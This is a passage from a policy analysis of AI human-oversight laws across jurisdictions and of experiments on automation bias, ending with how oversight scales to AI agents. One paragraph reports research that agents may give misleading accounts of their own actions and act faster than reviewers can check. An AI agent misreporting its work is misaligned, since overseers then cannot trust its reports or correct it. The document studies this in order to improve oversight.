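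Access would be the main obstacle. Rani and colleagues planned to study 16 establishments but managed 11, partly because many firms refused. They suspected that some firms that agreed wanted to promote themselves as examples of good practice. Lenders that volunteered their records might also have the most careful managers. Financial regulators can require banks to hand over lending records, so a regulator's study could include lenders that would not volunteer.

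## What human oversight rules require in different jurisdictions

A lender that uses the same credit-scoring tool in Dublin, London, Seoul, Tokyo, Shanghai and Denver has different duties to supervise it in each city. Some laws require the lender to appoint trained people who can overrule the tool. Others only require it to let customers ask for a human review, and Japan's AI law requires neither. The table covers organisations that use AI for important decisions about people, such as loans and jobs, but not the companies that build the tools.

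| Law | Who must oversee | Power and training | Records | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | People the organisation assigns | Competence, training, authority and support | System logs, at least six months | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Oversight duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | A supervisor for "high-impact" AI | Not specified | Safety documents, five years | 30 million won | In force, fines on hold |
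| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Nobody | None | None | None | In force |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | Nobody in advance | Not specified | Impact assessments, three years | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | In force |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | Someone who intervenes on request | "Meaningful" involvement | No specific log | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force |
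| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A reviewer, on request after a bad outcome | Training, and authority to override | Three years | $20,000 per violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy regulations | Nobody, but real human review exempts a tool | Skill to interpret the output, and authority to change the decision | Risk assessments, five years | About $8,000 per intentional violation | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

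When the OECD interviewed managers in six countries in 2024, none of these rules applied there yet, so the rules cannot explain the differences it found unless firms were already preparing for them. Older laws, such as the GDPR and the German rules on works councils, could still explain those differences.

### The European Union's oversight duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements short of a ban for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for hiring, evaluating workers and scoring consumers' credit. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

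The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

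These rules don't require a person to approve every decision, except when software identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. In that case, two competent people must separately confirm each match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that deploys an AI system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must monitor the system and, if the system appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, suspend it and alert the authorities. It must tell workers before it uses the system on them, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already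 have.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is often too short to learn whether a decision was right, since a borrower may default two years after getting a loan. Banks keep the logs under financial law, which may require longer. The logs also don't have to include what the overseer thought before seeing the output, so an inspector could see that Firm A's managers accepted 94% of recommendations, but not whether they had already reached the same conclusions themselves.

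A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing them took effect six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments are separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's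 *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Many tools may remain exempt after the new date, because the Act will cover systems already on the market before then only if their design later changes significantly. A firm could therefore buy one of these systems for hiring in 2029 and use it without an Article 14 overseer, provided the vendor has not significantly changed the design. Vendors update software often, so some products may lose the exemption quickly, but it also gives vendors a reason to avoid major redesigns. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

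A related duty on AI literacy has already applied to organisations using any AI system since February 2025. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support the development of staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

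### Arguments for and against the European approach

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (*Better together?*, 2025) give three reasons for having a person oversee AI. A person may catch errors and bias. Unlike software, a person can also be held responsible. Finally, a person can respond to circumstances the system does not take into account, as when a manager gives more time to a bereaved employee whom software has flagged for missing deadlines. They conclude that the EU AI Act only partly serves these aims, but still regard human oversight as a crucial part of governing AI.

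The evidence on vendors is another argument for Article 14. In the RealPage case, the Justice Department alleged that the company had made its rent recommendations easier to accept than to refuse. Landlords could not easily have redesigned that software. A duty on providers puts responsibility on the companies that design the software, and it protects overseers in firms without their own technical staff.

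Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on providers alone, although the bias depends on the deploying organisation's choices as well as the system's design. For example, even an excellent warning built into a tool may not help users who must clear 200 files a day. Article 26 partly addresses this by obliging the deployer to give overseers "the necessary support", but it does not mention time or workload. Corrêa and colleagues similarly object that the provider chooses most of the oversight measures without knowing where the system will be used, and that the Act does not require provider and deployer to work out those measures together before use begins.

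Enforcement is another difficulty. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority needs to know what the right decision was, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can establish this for many decisions. The problem is acute in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how well rejected candidates would have done. It is less serious for a tool that reads medical scans, because later tests can show who was ill. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, so that authorities could at least check whether a firm had used methods supported by some evidence.

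Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that overconfident overseers can also rely on a system too little. They add that explanations of a system's output, which the Act encourages, can increase trust in a malfunctioning system, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the researcher Ben Green's proposal to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An organisation would first have to justify using a system and evaluate it, and a democratic body would then review and approve it. This would not depend on one employee staying alert, but it would be slow, and a good system could still get worse after approval. Human and institutional oversight could also be used together.

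### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to organisations that develop "high-impact" AI or offer services based on it, and lists hiring and loan screening among the areas where AI can count as high-impact. These organisations must arrange for people to manage and supervise the system, plan for its risks and, as far as is technically possible, explain its results. The government's enforcement decree requires them to publish the supervisor's name and contact details and to keep their safety documents for five years. Unlike the EU AI Act, the Korean law does not list what supervisors must be able to do or require them to have particular training.

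The law currently applies to few systems. When it took effect, officials indicated that hardly anything beyond highly automated vehicles would count as high-impact, because in most other systems a person still makes the final decision. A firm may therefore have no duty to supervise a system properly if a person has the final say, even if that person approves everything. Penalties are also light. The ministry can order a firm to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000, if it ignores the order, but the government has suspended fines for at least a year.

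Since March 2024, a separate rule in Korea's personal data law has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them and, in some cases, refuse the decision.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, calls on businesses to try to make active use of AI and to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the firms involved, but the Act contains no fines and does not require human oversight of algorithmic decisions. Only the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business recommend keeping humans in control.

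China regulates automated decisions mainly by giving rights to the people they affect. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. Organisations must assess how automated decision-making will affect people before they use it, and keep the assessment for at least three years. Fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Regulators can also fine the responsible managers personally, which gives Chinese managers a reason for caution that the EU AI Act does not directly provide.

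Under Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, platforms that use software to assign work must protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, hours and penalties. The rules set no fine for breaching these duties and leave the penalty to other laws. China also requires a second expert review of the ethics of developing highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. This review is closer to Green's institutional oversight than to Article 14, because the experts examine the system before anyone uses it.

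### Britain and the American states

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by automated means alone, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions, let them object, and have a person intervene if asked. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can clarify that term through regulations. The Act does not require the person who intervenes to be trained.

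The United States has no general federal law on algorithmic decisions. The most ambitious state law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, would have required impact assessments of high-risk systems, but the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to worries about overregulation, and links the same worries to the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

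Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, healthcare and public benefits, with exemptions for many insurers and healthcare providers. An organisation must tell people in advance that it uses automated technology. If the outcome is bad for someone, the organisation must explain within 30 days what part the technology played, and offer a human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable".

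Colorado describes the reviewer in the most detail of any jurisdiction in the table. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". This comes close to banning automation bias, whereas the EU requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

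But Colorado's reviewer sees only refusals and other bad outcomes that people contest. Suppose a lender's tool refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of those refused ask for a review. The reviewer sees 20 files and none of the mistaken approvals. In the earlier credit example, lending to a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so the lender would want its staff to check approvals first. Colorado's law requires them to review contested refusals, where much of the harm from a mistake falls on the applicant. A reviewer who thinks mainly of the lender's losses will uphold nearly all of those refusals.

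Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Violations fall under the state's consumer protection act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 each. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

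Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay the start of Colorado's new AI law. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 only if the attorney general has finished the required rules by then. The bill sets that deadline for the rules, but its clause on the starting date does not include this condition.

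According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's privacy regulations exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review from their definition of automated decision-making technology. A Californian employer whose recruiters properly examine each recommendation can therefore avoid the duties attached to that technology, including the duty to let most applicants opt out. Like the SCHUFA ruling in Europe, this gives firms a reason to show that their staff do not simply follow the software. Colorado has no such blanket exclusion. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, but it does not require a human reviewer.

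### What the rules assume about trust

Most legislators who described a human overseer were worried that people would trust software too much. The EU explicitly mentions automation bias, and Colorado bans defaulting to the software's output. The British test of meaningful involvement and the European guidance on Article 22 are aimed at staff who approve whatever the software recommends.

None of these laws mentions algorithm aversion. An overseer who understands a system's strengths, as Article 14 requires, should also know when to follow it. But no organisation has to count the good recommendations its staff reject, so a firm whose managers overrule an accurate tool out of habit would probably satisfy every law in the table. Zara's managers, for example, overruled many price recommendations in favour of an old rule of thumb, which would not have broken any of these laws.

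A warning about automation bias can do harm if it makes people more cautious about everything. Suppose Firm A's managers respond to one by following 10 percentage points fewer of all recommendations, right and wrong alike. With a tool that is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, they now reject 80 more good recommendations and avoid 20 bad ones. The warning pays off only if following a wrong recommendation costs more than four times as much as rejecting a right one. In general, for a tool with accuracy p, the cost ratio has to exceed

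p / (1 − p)

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If a system that makes yes-or-no recommendations is right 95% of the time, overrides improve accuracy only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Awareness of automation bias helps much more if it teaches reviewers which recommendations to doubt, but Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether it does.

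Japan's law comes closest to assuming that organisations trust AI too little. The government promoted it partly because Japan was behind other countries in using AI and many of its people were uneasy about the technology. The OECD's finding of low adoption in Japan is consistent with that view, but managers there mostly blamed cost, which a general call to use AI does not reduce. Encouraging firms to buy software also does not help their managers judge its output.

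Other rules leave the matter to the organisation. China's law gives the affected person a right to refuse but does not specify how far managers should rely on a tool. Korea's law requires a supervisor but does not describe how that person should judge. American bank regulators also left more to organisations when they withdrew their guidance on model risk in April 2026. In that guidance, they had asked banks to track overrides, which would show both too much trust and too little. None of the laws in the table requires this.

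### Rules for the most capable models

Separate rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In these rules, human control usually means that people can keep a model from acting against their wishes, whereas the laws above concern a manager's power to reject a recommendation. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In California, large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act also imposes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

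American federal policy is formally voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Firms that had built those models into their work lost them for almost three weeks, regardless of how carefully their staff supervised the models.

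*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. So far it is only a proposal and is not binding.

Statements by the United States and China are even vaguer. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in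 any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has said who would exercise this control or what training and authority they would need, all of which the EU and Colorado specify for loan decisions.

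## How different levels of trust would affect oversight of more capable AI

Two lenders can obey the same oversight law and still check their software very differently. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to overrule a system, but does not specify how often they should do so. Finding out whether people in different countries would use this power differently takes an experiment, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one with professionals in Italy and Germany.

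### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants in 2023. Each applicant did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a lending game in which they borrowed 100 points, turned them into 300 and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software on the results to predict who would do well. Their "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while their "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

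The team then recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. About a third chose without help, a third saw the fair version's grades and a third saw the generic version's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on those grades might lead them to discriminate.

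The professionals hardly followed either version. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory version as often as the fair one, so the warning seems to have made little difference.

Lenders with the generic version of the software got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 by following it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, calls their reluctance to follow the software algorithm aversion. The label is reasonable, but the 120 probably overstates how well the software would have done with new applicants, because the researchers had no separate group to test it on.

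Low reliance did not protect applicants from the software's bias. Professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women, but men who saw the generic version's grades, which strongly favoured male applicants, were biased against women. The fair version removed men's gender bias, but German professionals who used it still favoured German applicants over Italian ones. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

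People in the two countries said they had relied on the software to a similar degree. On a four-point scale, German bankers averaged 2.6 and Italian bankers 2.5, while German recruiters averaged 2.9 and Italian recruiters 2.8. After controls, the national gap was 0.05 points, and with 951 answers, a true gap of more than about 0.17 points is unlikely. The gap between banking and human resources was larger, at about 0.3 points. Gaudeul and colleagues report the 55% follow rate for both countries together, so the countries' follow rates can't be compared directly.

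People who said they had relied on the software were no more likely than others to have followed it. German and Italian bankers reported similar reliance, although 32% of the Germans had never used such a system at work, compared with 7% of the Italians.

One national difference was that the generic version of the tool, which graded Germans above Italians, changed Italian professionals' choices more than German professionals' choices. The Germans had already favoured Germans when choosing alone. The tool therefore seems to have made the two countries' decisions more alike by spreading a bias.

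The experiment has limits as a forecast. Participants made only 12 choices and never learned how their applicants had performed, so they could not discover that the software was useful. Italy and Germany are also both EU members with similar rules on automated decisions, so a comparison with the United States or Japan might have found a larger gap.

### When people follow wrong advice

Other recent experiments have found the opposite error. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States, not all of them recruiters, four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Participants chose white and non-white men equally often without AI, but when a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research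 Says*, adds that people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant still shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

The gap between 55% and 90% probably has more to do with differences between the tasks than between Americans and Europeans. Wilson and colleagues matched the main candidates' work histories for quality, so participants often had no reason to prefer one candidate, and following the AI didn't lead them to a worse one. The applicants in the Joint Research Centre's study differed in education, income and interview scores, and the professionals taking part had views on all three. The American result still matters for oversight, because reviewers in real hiring also face many similar candidates. In a survey that Wilson cites in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring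 tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

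The way software presents its advice can reduce the damage. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors faced a similar test. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from the ratings of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the traffic light is a useful check only if the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistakes.

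The best recent evidence on managers comes from *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025). Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident and made worse forecasts, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and made better ones. However, all the forecasts were for one company, and the optimists might have looked better if its shares had risen more sharply.

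Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. When AI gave tutors wrong labels in a teaching task, they answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online (*AI Knows Best?*, 2025). Professionals can also give AI too little weight, as radiologists did in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), where AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

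Research on the public has linked trust to following bad advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports that people who trusted AI more were more vulnerable to its errors. The professionals in Italy and Germany showed no such link between what they said and what they did, so the finding may not carry over to managers.

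*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) allows a direct comparison with the invented Firms A and B. Its participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they followed about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the wrong advice. They rejected correct advice as often as Firm B but caught errors only about half as often. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong.

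Field evidence is just as mixed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who made more exceptions to job-test recommendations tended to make worse hires. However, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a real recruitment platform drew up candidate lists that were fairer to women and men than the AI's, and that more deliberation made them fairer still. The same human intervention might therefore make hiring less accurate but fairer, and if an oversight rule does not state its aim, reviewers cannot know from it which matters more.

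### A tool that is right 98% of the time

More capable AI would make fewer mistakes, which changes how useful caution is. For example, Firms A and B might keep their habits while the tool goes from being right in 800 of 1,000 cases to 980.

| | Firm A | Firm B | A firm that always follows the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations rejected | 49 | 294 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 18 | 4 | 20 |
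| Correct decisions | 933 | 702 | 980 |

Firm B now rejects 245 more good recommendations than Firm A and follows 14 fewer wrong ones. Its caution is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does more than 17.5 times (245 / 14) as much harm as rejecting a good one. At 80% accuracy, the threshold was 1.43 times.

Liability can push the cost of an error above or below that line. Suppose a followed error costs a firm 10 units in a country where courts rarely award damages and 30 units in a country where they often do. Rejecting a good recommendation costs 1 unit in both. These are the losses per 1,000 cases:

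| Cost of a followed error | Tool right 80% of the time | Tool right 98% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (low liability) | Firm A 1,840, Firm B 640 | Firm A 229, Firm B 334 |
| 30 (high liability) | Firm A 5,440, Firm B 1,440 | Firm A 589, Firm B 414 |

With the weaker tool, Firm B's caution is better in both countries. With the stronger one, it is better only where liability is high, so a rational firm would check less where liability is low. Better software would thus create a national difference in oversight without any change in culture or trust. At 99.9% accuracy, the break-even cost would be about 357, and the difference would disappear again except for the most damaging mistakes.

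These results are calculated for hypothetical firms, and the law could also have the opposite effect. If courts came to expect managers to follow a highly accurate tool, a manager who rejected good advice would face liability, making caution more expensive. A firm that never pays for wrongful rejections may serve its own interests by following the tool every time, even though the tool's errors harm applicants.

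Higher stakes may not make people better at checking either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy raised their accuracy only from 9% to 16%, while people without the AI reached 27%. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A professional who could be sued has more at stake than a paid volunteer.

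The example's weakest assumption is that follow rates stay the same. Compared with always following the tool, a firm's overrides pay when c, the cost of a followed error relative to a rejected good recommendation, exceeds

p / (1 − p) × (share of good recommendations rejected) / (share of wrong recommendations rejected)

where p is the tool's accuracy. At 98%, the first term is 49. The result is 18.4 for Firm B, 24.5 for Firm A and about 35 for people who behaved like the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. If Firm B's managers came to trust the better tool and rejected only 10% of its good recommendations, but still caught half of its errors, the figure would fall to 9.8. Caution would then be worthwhile in many more cases.

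Managers probably would not adjust so well. If a tool were 98% accurate, a manager who handles 50 cases a week would encounter one error a week on average, and would get little practice at spotting them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A better tool's remaining errors may also be harder to see, and organisations may give it more important decisions, so each error would do more harm.

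### When AI acts instead of advising

So far, a person has had to accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation before anything happens. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, sending messages or making payments, and an action takes effect unless someone stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for the overseer and notes that they were designed for software that gives a person an output to judge. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results.

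*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review. People who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did, so reading an agent's own summary is a weak check. This is a position paper and does not measure how many actions people review, but comparing how fast agents act with how fast people can review is enough to see the problem.

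Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and staff have time to check 200 actions chosen at random. They will see about two harmful ones. Reviewers as alert as Firm B's, who catch 80% of errors, would stop an average of 1.6 harmful actions a day, while reviewers like Firm A's, who catch 10%, would stop 0.2. To stop half of the harmful actions, the alert reviewers would have to check 6,250 actions a day, which at a minute each would take 13 people working full time.

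Choosing which actions to check then matters more than how sceptical the reviewers are. If the software flagged 200 actions, including 60 of the harmful ones, the alert reviewers would stop 48 of those 60 and the trusting reviewers would stop six. Even the trusting reviewers would do better with the flags than the alert ones did without them. But a company that relies on flags must trust whoever designed them. Actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting a file or completing a payment, also have to be stopped before they happen.

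An agent's mistakes also add up over a task. If each step is right 98% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the agent will complete a 20-step task without error only about 67% of the time. A manager used to a tool that is right 98% of the time could badly overestimate an agent with the same accuracy per step, although agents that notice and fix their own mistakes would do better than 67%.

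Trust would then matter mainly before the agent starts work, when a firm decides what the agent may do alone. A trusting firm might let it send rejection letters, while a wary one might only let it draft them. But wary firms would not necessarily oversee the agent better. If one required approval for every step of 50 daily tasks, averaging 20 steps each, its staff would face 1,000 requests a day and might soon click through them as readily as Firm A's managers. This is an inference from the research on fatigue, and no study has compared trusting and wary firms in this way.

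### Would countries drift apart or grow alike?

Oversight could diverge between countries because the laws leave room for differences. The EU will require trained overseers for high-risk systems, while Japan's AI law requires none, and even under the same law, a firm's managers decide how much to delegate. As the liability example suggests, national courts could influence those decisions more as tools improve. Differences could also reinforce themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand work to AI lose the skills they need to supervise it. If they are right, staff in countries that delegate early would become less able to notice errors, while staff in wary countries would keep those skills but learn less about the tools.

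Cerar and colleagues found that managers from stricter cultures relied more on AI advice, although their sample was small. National events may also affect how people use AI advice. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports several experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. People in an earlier sample were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, but the civil servants were not. The scandal may have made them more alert, but they may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

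The Joint Research Centre, however, found hardly any difference in stated reliance between Germans and Italians who used the same software. Shared vendors are one reason to expect reliance to become more similar across countries. The trials with doctors and Zara's changes to its pricing screen both altered people's decisions by changing what they saw, and a vendor could make such a change in every country at once.

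Multinational companies could have the same effect by setting common rules on when to override the software. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews with 13 of its participants, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If managers elsewhere think the same way, a head office's rules could outweigh national habits. But the sample was small, and airline pilots' attitudes to automation varied much more by country than by airline.

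Firms might also adopt the strictest country's rules everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that companies often apply EU rules worldwide, but mainly when running separate versions of a product would be difficult or expensive. This implies that some parts of oversight would spread and others would not. The table is based on inference because the EU's oversight duties have not yet started.

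| Part of oversight | Who mostly decides it | Likely to spread across borders? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs, warnings and a stop button | The vendor | Yes, because one version is cheaper to maintain |
| Which actions need approval | The employer | Within a multinational, if head office sets the rule |
| Reviewers' training and time | The local office | Often not, because each office can save money on them |
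| Who pays for a mistake | National law | No |

Vendors can sell a tool with different settings in different countries, as happens when German works councils have its most intrusive functions switched off. Even where the tool has the same stop button, an office in Dublin might have someone with the time and authority to press it while an office in Tokyo does not.

Similar oversight everywhere would not necessarily be safer. If firms in every country used the same vendor's agent and checked only the actions it flagged, they would all miss the same errors. A less trusting firm that also checked a random sample of unflagged actions might find those errors first. It would have to pay for the extra checks, but the more trusting firms would benefit too if it reported the errors to the vendor.
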